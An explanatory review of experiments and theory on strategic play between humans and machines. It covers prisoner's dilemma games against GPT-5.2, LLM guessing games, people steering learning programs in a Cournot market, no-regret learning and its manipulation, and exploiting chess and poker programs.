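Expectations matter differently when the same two players meet repeatedly. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants at two British universities play the prisoner's dilemma, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. Each participant played seven games, facing either a new person or a fresh copy of the AI every time, and received 8p for each point earned in one of those games.

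One group played the AI without chatting. A second could chat with it before the first round of each game, and a third before every round. A fourth played other people and could chat before every round. Everyone knew whether they faced an AI or a person.

Without chat, participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One conversation at the start of each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%.

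Clever exploitation does not easily explain the low figure without chat. The AI's play most resembled tit-for-tat. Against that strategy, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points a round, or 150 in an average five-round game, while one who always defects earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total. Participants opened with cooperation in only 50–65% of these games, while the AI did so in at least 98%. Many of them probably did not expect the AI to cooperate, or did not expect it to retaliate. Some seem to have learned this by playing, since the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

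Participants who talked with the AI before a game knew roughly what rule it would follow as well as what kind of opponent it was. In 98% of these conversations, the AI stated its rule, most often tit-for-tat, and it nearly always warned that it would answer a defection with one of its own. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that later conversations added little because the AI opened cooperatively and rarely defected first, so cooperation seldom needed repair. When cooperation did break down in the games with chat, the participant had defected first in 82% of cases with a single conversation and in 95% with chat every round.

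The AI's warnings were less reliable than its promises. With chat every round, players carried out their threats in only half of the 108 cases where the other side had just defected. This count combines both sides, although the paper describes it as participants failing to follow through. The AI made threats in 64% of its conversations and participants in under 2%, so the AI probably made most of the threats that were not carried out.

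#### Cooperation with people and with the AI

When participants could chat before every round, they cooperated with other people 76% of the time, about 8 percentage points less than with the AI. The difference was borderline significant over all seven games and only 3 points in the last three. Anwar and Georgalos therefore found no sign that people cooperated less with a machine once the two sides could talk.

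This comparison does not isolate the effect of the label, because the AI also behaved differently from the human partners. It opened with cooperation almost every time and wrote long messages about strategy. Messages between people had a median length of two words, and only 3% of them stated a rule. The two groups also played in different laboratories, and human pairs had 40 seconds to chat, while people facing the AI had 120. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it cannot show whether conversation removed a machine penalty or whether no penalty existed.

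The researchers also estimated which strategies participants used by finding the mixture of six candidates that best fitted everyone's choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. Three of the candidates were always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. A fourth, grim trigger, cooperates until the other side defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that turned out well and changes one that turned out badly. The last candidate punishes a defection by defecting for two rounds.

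| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat per game | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds in which participants cooperated** | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| **Estimated share of participants using:** | | | | |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
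| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Two-round punishment | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

When players could chat every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat against people and unconditional cooperation against the AI. Tit-for-tat did not appear against the AI. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with one another but cooperate unconditionally with an AI.

High cooperation makes that conclusion uncertain. Until someone defects, a player who always cooperates makes the same moves as one who plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so only the rounds after a defection can show which strategy a player is using. Those rounds made up 47% of the total without chat, 29% between people who could chat, and 16% with the AI and chat every round. The estimates are therefore weakest for the last group, which produced the striking result.

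The absence of tit-for-tat against the AI is statistically solid, but the rise in unconditional cooperation, from 15% to 40%, could be anywhere from zero to about 50 percentage points. The three strategies that respond to a defection in some other way add up to 54% against the AI. More than half of the participants may therefore have been ready to react if the AI defected, though not by simply copying its move, as was common between people. The AI seldom defected first, so they rarely had occasion to react.

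#### Why the result differs from one-shot games

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects a machine to cooperate can exploit it, and this is easier because people feel less guilt towards machines. In a repeated game, however, a player who expects the machine to cooperate *for as long as she does* has a selfish reason to cooperate too.

Repetition alone doesn't guarantee this. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (2024), Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues found that people cooperated less with algorithms than with one another, even in long games. Their participants could not talk to the algorithm, and Anwar and Georgalos's participants who faced GPT-5.2 without chat did not cooperate much either. Players have to know that their cooperation will be returned, and one conversation with an agent that kept to its stated rule seems to have been enough. However, Anwar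 and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected of the AI, so the claim that conversation worked by changing beliefs is inferred from how they played. Participants may also have felt bound by promises they had made in the chat.

### When the player is a language model

Language models also play differently when a prompt describes their opponents as machines. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the guessing game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three versions of the prompt differed only in whether they described the opponents as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times.

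Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AI models than against people. The median guess of these 21 was 20 against people and zero against AI models. GPT-5, for instance, typically guessed about 22 against people and zero in both other versions. The remaining seven were mostly older or smaller models. GPT-3.5 typically chose 50 regardless of the opponent, as it had in Barak and Costa-Gomes's study.

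No opponents existed, so only the wording of the label could have changed the guesses. The mechanism also looks the same as in the student experiment, where people choose a lower number because they expect a more rational opponent.

Kim interprets the pattern as a sign that the models believe humans are inferior reasoners, and warns that such models may discount what people tell them. But 20 is a good guess against people. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment averaged 29 against one another, and two-thirds of 29 is about 19. A model that predicted human play accurately would give the same answer even if it had no view about anyone's worth.

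The students' belief in machine rationality may also fit newer models better than it fitted GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that leading models can play repeated rock-paper-scissors with more strategic depth than people. But a person who expects a new model to guess zero in the guessing game could still be wrong, because the model's guess depends on what it has been told about its opponents. A model told that it is playing against people will probably guess about 20.

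#### What the test says about self-awareness

Kim presents the test as a measure of self-awareness, defined as "the capacity to differentiate strategic reasoning based on opponent type". By this standard, 21 of the 28 models are self-aware. Kim means a functional ability, not consciousness, but the definition is too broad even for that. People who guess lower against graduate students than against undergraduates also adjust to the type of opponent, and doing so requires no self-knowledge. A program that stored one answer for each of the three versions of the prompt would also pass.

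The comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" bears most directly on the self, and here the effect nearly vanishes. The median difference was zero, and the average difference between the models' typical guesses was 1.15 points, compared with almost 16 between people and AI models. Twelve of the 21 models already had a median of zero against other AI models and could not go lower, so the test could have missed a larger effect. Even the small remaining difference has a simpler explanation, because "like you" hints that all the players will reason alike, which in this game implies a guess of zero. Kim also acknowledges that the results may depend on the wording, including the instruction to "take a deep breath and think step-by-step".

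A low guess may not involve much reasoning about opponents, because the guessing game is famous and its answer appears in many texts of the kind that models learn from. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes that a model's depth of reasoning is fixed in training and tied to the category of game it recognises. On this hypothesis, the words "AI models" might prompt the textbook solution, and "humans" the well-known results of experiments with people. In *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), as Dagaev and colleagues summarise it, the models guessed closer to the equilibrium than people did, yet failed to use the winning strategy in the two-player version, where zero can never lose. This fits the hypothesis, because a player who understood why zero is the equilibrium should find the two-player game easier.

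In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) show that a model can respond to being told that it is playing itself without recognising itself. They had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public-goods game. Each model received 10 points a round, and the researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 before dividing them equally. Some prompts described the opponent as "another AI agent", and others gave it the model's own name. In the first two of the three studies, that name was false. GPT-4o, for example, was told it was playing GPT-4o when its opponent was Claude Sonnet 4.

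The false name changed average contributions by as much as 4 points out of 10, and the direction depended on the rest of the prompt. In the first study, most models instructed to put the common good first gave less when they were told they were playing themselves, while those with selfish instructions gave more. The differences shrank in the second study, when the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round. When both sides had selfish instructions, the name raised Claude Sonnet 4's contributions by 3.3 points in the first study but only 0.5 in the second. In the third study, where four copies of the same model actually played together, Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to favour the common good gave up to 2.5 points more when it was told the others were copies of itself, the reverse of what it had done in the first study.

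## How a learning algorithm can be led by its opponent

The chatbots in the guessing game chose their numbers without seeing anything the students did. Many other machine agents adjust to their opponent's earlier moves, and a player who works out how they adjust can steer them, for example by accepting a lower profit now so that the machine later makes a move that suits her better. Economists call this strategic teaching, and Dürsch and colleagues designed their market game to see whether people do it.

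### Leading a market rival

More than 600 people took part, most of them over the internet and 50 in a laboratory in Bonn. Each participant ran a firm that competed with one other firm, run by a program, for 40 rounds. In every round, both firms chose how much of the same product to make, a set-up that economists call a Cournot duopoly. The price started at 109 and fell by 1 for each unit that either firm produced, but never went below zero. Each unit cost 1 to make. As long as the price stayed above zero, a firm therefore earned:

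profit = (108 − own output − other firm's output) × own output

At a price of zero, a firm lost 1 on every unit it had made.

A firm that knows its rival's output does best by subtracting it from 108 and producing half of what remains. If the rival makes 36 units, the best response is also 36, so the Nash equilibrium is 36 units each. Each firm then earns (108 − 72) × 36 = 1,296. If both cut back to 27, they would earn 1,458 each, but either could then gain by producing more.

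One of the five programs made the best response to the participant's previous output, plus a small random error. Suppose a participant makes 54 units every round. The program responds with 27, so she earns (108 − 81) × 54 = 1,458 and the program earns 729. Her best response to 27 is about 40, which would earn her 1,640 in a single round. But the program would respond to 40 by raising its output to 34, and if she kept taking the largest immediate profit, both outputs would drift back towards 36. By staying at 54, she gives up 182 points a round to keep the program's output low. She is acting as a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits to a move first, knowing that the other will best-respond to it.

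The most successful participant against this program made 55 units in all 40 rounds. Another found something cleverer, a cycle of four outputs. Without the program's random errors, it works like this:

| Participant's output | Program's output | Participant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The participant averages 1,520 points a round, more than a steady leader earns. Producing 108 units drives the price to zero and loses the participant 108 points, but the best response to 108 is to produce nothing, so the program leaves the market for a round.

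A player alone in the market would earn the most, 2,916 points, by making 54 units. This participant made 70 and gave up 256 points, but the program then made only 19 units instead of 27, which was worth 432 points to the participant in the next round. The third step did the same on a smaller scale. An output of about 44 would have earned 90 points more, but making 54 held the program to 27 in the fourth round instead of 32, which was worth another 210 points. In the fourth round, the participant no longer had a reason to restrain the program, because the participant was about to flood the market again and would lose 108 points however the program reacted. The participant's output of 42 was therefore almost exactly the best immediate response to 27.

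Alternating between 108 and 54 would have averaged 1,404, less than steady leadership. The best possible cycle is 108, 68, 54, 41, which averages 1,522, and the participant came within two units of that cycle at every step. This person played the same program three times and left the comments "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

### How well people did on average

Most people did much less well. The other four programs followed these rules:

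- **Fictitious play** made the best response to everything the participant had done so far, not just to the last round, so it reacted slowly.
- **Trial and error** moved its output up or down by 4, kept going if its profit rose and turned back if it fell. It went the wrong way 20% of the time.
- **Reinforcement** chose at random, favouring outputs close to those that had earned well before.
- **Imitation** copied whichever of the two firms' outputs had earned more in the previous round, with a small random error.

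Even against best response, fictitious play, and trial and error, first-time players earned slightly less on average than the 1,296 points of the Nash equilibrium. People who played again did better, and averaged more than 1,296 against best response and fictitious play. Against best response, the share who made at least 50 units in nearly every round rose from 19% among first-time players to 32% among repeat players. Some of this improvement may reflect who came back, since internet players chose whether to play again.

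A simulation gives better evidence that people were teaching the programs. Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who knew exactly what the program would produce next, including its random errors, and always took the largest immediate profit. Repeaters earned more than this player against the best-response, trial-and-error, and reinforcement programs. They could not have predicted the programs better than the simulated player did, so they must have gained by influencing what the programs did later.

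The highest scores came more from luck. Nine of the ten top players faced the reinforcement program, which could get stuck at a very low output if its early choices happened to score well. The overall winner averaged 2,117 points a round against a program stuck at about 10 units, and described their method, in German, as a "rule of thumb".

Nobody managed to exploit the imitation program. Both firms earn the same margin on each unit, so whenever that margin is positive, the larger firm makes more money. If a participant makes 54 units against the program's 36, she earns 972 and it earns 648. The program then copies her, and at 54 units each, neither firm earns anything. She can't lead the program to cut its output by cutting her own, either. If she makes only 27 units, she earns less than the program, so it doesn't copy her. Participants' profits were less than half of what they were against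 the three easier programs, and even the best players fell short of 1,296.

But the imitation program earned little. It beat its human opponents on average only because both sides did badly. The most successful program was fictitious play, which settled at more than 1,000 points a round even though people exploited it. A firm choosing a pricing algorithm would probably prefer fictitious play to a program that nobody can exploit but that leaves every firm earning little.

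### Do people play differently because the rival is a program?

Participants in the market game produced 33% more than the Nash quantity on average, while people playing one another in a similar experiment produced 9% less than that quantity. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may produce less against another person because they think it unfair to push that person into the smaller share, fear retaliation, or believe that a person is harder to fool.

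This comparison can't isolate the label effect, because the programs also behaved differently from people. The incentives differed too. Internet players competed only for a place on a high-score table, while the 50 laboratory players earned money for their profits and exceeded the Nash quantity by only 17%. When the researchers paid other laboratory players a flat €10, output rose almost to the internet level.

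Earlier studies that Dürsch and colleagues cite found no such difference. In 1987, Walker, Smith and Cox had people bid in auctions against programs that followed the equilibrium strategy, and people who knew this bid much as they did against other people. Shachat and Swarthout (2002) used repeated two-action games in which the only equilibrium requires both sides to randomise, and people again played much the same way against learning programs as against people. The auction programs' strategy was fixed, so participants could not influence it. The learning programs did respond to people's mistakes, but too weakly to earn much from them. Perhaps people change their play only where they can see a gain from leading a machine, and in the Cournot game they could see it quickly, because the program's output fell soon after they raised their own.

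### How complex a pattern people can detect

A player has to notice how a program reacts before she can exploit its reactions. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* draws on an experiment by Brockbank and Vul (2024) that tested the limits of this ability. Each of 411 people played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 bots. They knew the bot's strategy was fixed, but not what it was.

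Some bots chose each move by a rule based on a small part of the recent history, and followed that rule 90% of the time. One such rule is to play whatever beats the opponent's last move. If a person has just played scissors, this bot will probably play rock, so she should play paper. The bot will then probably play scissors, so she should play rock. Someone who spots the rule can keep countering the bot this way and win about nine rounds in ten.

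People won far more often than chance against the simpler bots. Against the three most complex bots of this kind, they won about as often as someone choosing at random, even though 300 rounds contained all the information they needed. Leading language models of 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, found the patterns sooner and did better than people against two of those three bots, but they also failed against the most complex one.

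The researchers searched for short computer programs that predicted each kind of player's choices. The simplest program that predicted people well counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept separate counts depending on the opponent's previous move, so it could represent a rule such as "paper usually follows rock". The program for people could still pick up some of these patterns indirectly, by learning which of its own moves did well after each combination of moves. These programs describe average behaviour, and an expert player might well notice more.

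The remaining bots learned by looking for sequences in a person's moves, predicting the next move and playing whatever would beat it. A person can lead a bot like this by repeating a pattern until the bot predicts it, then breaking the pattern. But people mostly won less often against these bots than against the fixed ones. To lead them, a person has to keep track of what the bot will predict, whereas a participant in the Cournot game could lead the best-response program by making 54 units every round. The two experiments suggest that people can lead a learning machine when one steady action is enough, but that few can when they have to plan a sequence.

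### Regret as a measure of learning

Firms and other programs can plan much longer sequences than a person in an experiment. To work out how much such an opponent could gain, theorists first measure how well a learning rule performs, usually by its regret. Regret is the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, with the opponent's moves unchanged. Against the four-step cycle, the best-response program earned about 421 points a round. Its best single action, making 26 units every round, would have earned 514, so its regret was 93 points a round.

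A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game continues, whatever the opponent does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why a natural rule, "follow the leader" (called fictitious play when applied to a game), fails to achieve this. The learner always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far. If there are two actions, an opponent who can predict the choice can make it pay 0 and the alternative pay 1. The learner then earns nothing, while either action, played throughout, would have paid about half the time. Any rule without randomness has this weakness.

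Multiplicative weights, one of the standard no-regret algorithms, avoids the problem by choosing actions at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. It raises an action's weight whenever that action would have had a high payoff. For *n* rounds, *k* actions and payoffs between 0 and *h*, its expected regret per round is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*) if the learning rate is tuned to *n*.

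This limit is about 2% of the range of payoffs with three actions and 10,000 rounds. It rises to 69% with the 110 outputs the Cournot programs could choose from and only 40 rounds, so the guarantee is very weak in an encounter that short. Regret theory therefore applies best to machines that make the same kind of decision thousands of times, such as bidding and pricing programs.

### What an opponent can gain from a no-regret learner

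*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compared an opponent's gains with the Stackelberg value. This is the most she can earn per round by committing to one fixed, possibly randomized, strategy when the other player best-responds to it. In the Cournot game, it is roughly the steady leader's 1,458 points.

Their first result is that an opponent can guarantee herself almost the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no action that some other action, or mix of actions, always matches or beats. She plays the leader's strategy, adjusted slightly so that the response she wants is strictly the learner's best. Every other response then earns the learner less in each round, and a learner with little regret can't make such responses often. The opponent doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

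The second result gives three conditions, any one of which prevents the opponent from earning more than the Stackelberg value in the long run:

- the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount;
- the learner has only two actions;
- the learner has no swap regret, a stricter requirement than having no regret.

When none of these conditions holds, the opponent can sometimes earn much more. Deng and colleagues prove this with a small game. The version below uses round numbers, and each cell gives the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

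| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Opponent plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent gains only when she plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, and she can't profit from this with a fixed strategy. If she plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and she loses 2 a round. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, she averages zero or less when the learner plays Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

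Now suppose the learner nearly always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Researchers call such learners "mean-based", and multiplicative weights is one example. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for another 500. Over the first half, Left's total rises to 50 points, Right's stays at zero, and Middle's falls to −500. The learner plays Left, and the opponent earns nothing yet.

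After the switch to Bottom, Left loses its 50 points within 50 rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now give the learner 1 point every round, but Middle's total is still hundreds of points below zero and doesn't reach zero until the last round. The opponent gets 2 points in each of the remaining 450 rounds, or 900 in total.

The learner finishes with zero points. Playing Middle or Right throughout would also have earned zero, and playing Left throughout would have lost 450 points. Since no single action would have scored higher, the learner's regret is zero by the usual measure.

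### Why swap regret protects a learner

Swap regret measures this mistake. For each action the learner played, we calculate how much more it could have earned by playing one other action in all of those rounds, and swap regret is the sum of these amounts. In the example, the learner played Right in 450 rounds in which Middle would have earned it 1 point more per round, so its swap regret is 450. An algorithm with no swap regret in the long run could not have stayed with Right for so long.

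The proof that such an algorithm limits the opponent to the Stackelberg value groups the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has no swap regret, Right must have been a best response, or very nearly, to the mixture of actions the opponent used in the rounds where the learner played Right. The Stackelberg value is by definition the most the opponent can earn from any mixture to which the learner best-responds, so she can't have averaged more than that in those rounds. The same argument applies to Left and Middle.

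The two-action condition follows from this. If a learner with only two actions can't gain by switching entirely to either one, it can't gain from any swap, so having no regret is enough.

If the payoffs always add up to the same amount, as in two-player poker, the opponent's extra profit would be the learner's loss and would show up as ordinary regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies the small gains an opponent can still make while the algorithm is learning. The opponent can profit while the learner is still abandoning its bad actions, and from the learner's delay in reacting to changes. With standard learning rates, these gains grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average gain per round becomes negligible.

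Avoiding swap regret still doesn't protect a learning algorithm from a Stackelberg leader. A program that makes 27 units against an opponent who always makes 54 is playing its best response, so it has no regret, yet it earns 729 instead of the 1,296 it would earn in the Nash equilibrium. Avoiding swap regret would have kept the four-step cycle from working in the long run, but it would not have stopped the participant who made 55 units in every round.

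### Which learning rule to choose

Avoiding swap regret is not always the best choice for the learner either. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) considers a learner that must choose its algorithm without knowing its opponent's payoffs. The opponent then sees the algorithm and plays the sequence of actions that maximizes its own payoff. One algorithm dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and substantially more for some of them. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

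In some games, other algorithms dominate multiplicative weights and its close relatives, so a learner could switch to one of them and lose nothing, but no algorithm dominates one that has no swap regret. An opponent can also reach the same set of long-run outcomes against every algorithm without swap regret, even if the algorithms work differently, so she has no reason to target one rather than another.

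But there are infinitely many other Pareto-optimal algorithms, and some of them let the opponent lead, which can be good for both sides. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite research on contracts in which an employer and a learning worker both earn more when the worker's algorithm can be manipulated. They also cite the opposite case, an auction in which the seller changes the rules over time and takes everything that a mean-based bidder would have gained. A learner can use what it knows about its likely opponents. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the Pareto-optimal algorithms are exactly those that are best for some set of beliefs about what the opponent wants.

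These results cover games that a single payoff table can describe. For a wider class of games, *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that a learner is safe from manipulation exactly when it has no "profile swap regret", a related condition.

#### Several learners at once

The guarantees weaken on both sides when an opponent faces more than one learner. In an example from *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022), two learners try to match each other's choices. A third player earns 1 point a round if they settle on one matching pair and nothing if they settle on a second. Either pair leaves both learners without regret, so they may settle on the second, and the third player cannot prevent this. In another example, the learners cycle through three combinations and leave the third player with less than in any Nash equilibrium. D'Andrea proves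 that an opponent can still secure a lower minimum, which allows for correlation between the learners' moves, as in that cycle.

Learners also lose some protection. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes an online marketplace where sellers use algorithms to set prices and the owner tries to profit from them. Even if each seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing strategy over time. This is probably partly because the changes can make independent sellers move together in ways that a fixed strategy would not.

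Collina and colleagues designed a set of algorithms that removes this advantage when all the sellers use it. But each algorithm must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and they prove that any solution has the same computational difficulty in general. Sellers who shared secret random numbers could avoid the problem by acting as one player, but competitors may not trust each other enough to do so, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

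### How hard it is to find the best sequence

An opponent who wants to do better than steady leadership has to plan her whole sequence of moves, because each move changes how the learner will respond later. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that no efficient method can do this well in every game, even for an opponent who knows both players' payoffs and that the learner uses multiplicative weights. In some games, any efficient method falls short of the best sequence by at least a fixed amount per round. They proved this by building games in which a nearly optimal sequence would reveal a nearly optimal route for a travelling salesman, which is known to be hard to find.

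*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to opponents who may randomise. Its games encode a different puzzle, which is to choose as many points in a network as possible without choosing two that are connected. For each point, the opponent has one action that "activates" it, leading the learner to favour a response that is profitable for her, and another that "harvests" the profit until the learner stops favouring that response. If she activates two connected points, the learner starts to favour an "alarm" action that earns her nothing. To earn the most, she therefore has to solve the puzzle.

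Both results depend only on the assumption that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Nobody has proved this, but most computer scientists believe it. Neither requires the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long some of these problems take to solve.

This hardness gives a learner little protection in practice. It applies to worst cases that researchers constructed to prove it, and those cases grow with the number of rounds. Efficient methods already exist for several simpler settings, including some auctions and contracts, and games in which each side has two actions. In zero-sum games, an opponent can come close to the best sequence just by responding optimally to the learner's current probabilities in every round.

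An opponent can also profit without playing the best sequence. Linear programming can efficiently find the best fixed strategy for a Stackelberg leader, and that strategy earns almost the Stackelberg value against any single no-regret learner. In the Cournot game, a participant who didn't know the program's rule came within two points a round of the best possible cycle by trial and error.

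## How players search for weaknesses in game programs

Participants in the Cournot experiment could lead their rival because it adjusted to what they did. Most chess, poker and Go programs don't learn during a game, so opponents can't teach them to play differently. Opponents instead look for mistakes that the program will repeat. A person who loses to a trick usually stops falling for it, but the same trick can work repeatedly against a program that doesn't change.

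The search often involves moves that an expert would avoid against a person. Jason Les, a poker professional who played in both matches described below, wrote in Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* that against a computer you don't have to care what your opponent thinks of you or "how ridiculous your strategy may look". This would be a label effect, since the same odd bet would feel different against a person, but it is only one player's impression. Most of what follows depends instead on knowing how a particular program plays.

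### Slow plans against chess programs

Chess programs of the 1990s and early 2000s searched possible moves and replies to a limited depth, then scored the resulting positions with rules of thumb, such as counting the pieces. A program that searched 10 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, could not detect a threat that took 15 moves to develop. Short traps, which often catch people, almost never worked because the program calculated them completely. Strong players therefore developed a quiet style, often called anti-computer chess, in which they built up small, lasting advantages that would decide the game many moves beyond the program's search depth.

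Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, used this style in an eight-game match against the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. The program's developers had frozen its code before the match and given him a copy to practise against for several months. He won the second and third games with slow plans. He lost the fifth through a blunder and the sixth after giving up a piece for an attack, the kind of position programs defended best. He resigned that game, although later analysis suggests Deep Fritz probably could not have forced a win. The match ended 4–4.

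Playing against a program's weaknesses can also mean giving up one's own strengths. Kasparov wrote that in his 1997 match with Deep Blue, which he lost, he had been playing "anti-Kasparov chess" as well as anti-computer chess.

### What professionals found in Claudico

Poker players have more ways to search for a program's weaknesses, because they can vary their bets as well as their plans. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. One player must start by betting the "small blind" and the other the "big blind", which were 50 and 100 chips in the matches described here. Players can then fold and give up the pot, match the other's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips.

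The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for a computer to work out a strategy for each. So developers had their programs solve a smaller version, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only certain bet sizes.

Claudico, a program of this type from Carnegie Mellon University, played 20,000 hands against each of four leading professionals in April and May 2015. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers dealt the same cards at two tables with the sides reversed. The professionals won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's three creators, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level.

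Les told Business Insider that the professionals had caught Claudico "limping", or matching the big blind instead of raising, with too many bad hands. This revealed that its cards were weak. Ganzfried, however, reports that Claudico limped with almost 10% of its hands and that the professionals' own analysis suggested it had made money on them overall. Both accounts could be right, since limping can make money on average even if the program limps with some hands it should have folded.

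Ganzfried and Doug Polk, one of the four professionals, were more concerned about how Claudico handled unfamiliar bets. When an opponent's bet was not one of the sizes in its stored strategy, Claudico treated it as one of the two nearest sizes and chose between them at random. If the bet is a fraction *x* of the pot and the nearest sizes are *A* and *B*, the probability of treating it as *A* is:

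(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*))

If an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, *x* is 0.2, and the nearest stored sizes are no bet (0) and a quarter of the pot (0.25). The formula gives 0.05 / 0.30, or one-sixth, so one time in six Claudico would continue as if its opponent had not bet.

Such errors could grow as a hand went on. In one hand, Claudico folded after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, because it was following a strategy for a pot in which it had invested only about 7,000. It needed to win about 25% of the time for a call to be profitable, and it had a 33% chance against the hand its opponent held. A player who knows about this problem can choose awkward bet sizes on purpose.

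The developers could also be wrong about where the weaknesses were. During the match, they stopped Claudico from making very large bets in the final betting round because it was choosing the wrong weak hands to bluff with. Dong Kim, another of the professionals, told Ganzfried afterwards that, according to the players' analysis, Claudico had been making money on those bets.

### How much a strategy can lose

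A match result shows how much particular opponents won. Exploitability measures how much the worst possible opponent could win. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define it for a strategy σ as:

exploitability(σ) = *v* − min *u*(σ, τ)

Here *u*(σ, τ) is what the player earns on average by using strategy σ against an opponent's strategy τ, and the minimum is over all possible opponent strategies. The value of the game, *v*, is what the player earns when both sides play optimally.

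In rock-paper-scissors for £1 a round, two perfect players break even on average, so the game's value is zero. Suppose a program picks its moves at random, playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the rounds, loses 25% and ties the rest, so she gains 25p a round on average. No other strategy gains more, so the program's exploitability is 25p a round. A program that picks each move at random a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

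In any two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees a player an expected payoff of at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent could push the player below the value only by earning more than her own equilibrium payoff, and by definition she can't do that by changing her strategy alone. If a strategy is close to equilibrium, meaning that the opponent could gain only slightly by changing hers, the player can fall only slightly below the value. These guarantees hold from the first round, whereas a learner without swap regret is protected only in the long run.

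The guarantee doesn't hold with three players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them £1. If all three toss fair coins, they break even on average and none of them can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them choose heads every time, the third, still tossing a fair coin, differs from them in half the rounds and loses £1 a round on average. She loses despite keeping to her equilibrium strategy because the other two both changed theirs. Jeary and Turrini note that researchers disagree on which strategy to call optimal even in very small zero-sum games with several players. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, Meta's program Cicero had to negotiate for support as well as calculate its moves.

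#### Strong programs that were easy to exploit

A poker program's exploitability is how much the strongest possible opponent could win from it. Nobody could calculate this exactly for full no-limit poker, because finding that opponent was too large a problem. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) found a lower limit by measuring how much a simpler opponent won, since the strongest one would win at least as much. The simpler opponent had access to the program's strategy. After each of the program's bets, it worked out how likely the program was to hold each possible pair of cards, then chose the bet with the highest expected winnings, looking only one action ahead.

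| Result | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| Largest margin between the top three programs in a 2016 competition | under 2.4 |
| Professionals' margin over Claudico | 9.2 |
| Loss from folding every hand immediately | 75 |
| Loss by leading programs to Lisý and Bowling's opponent | several hundred |

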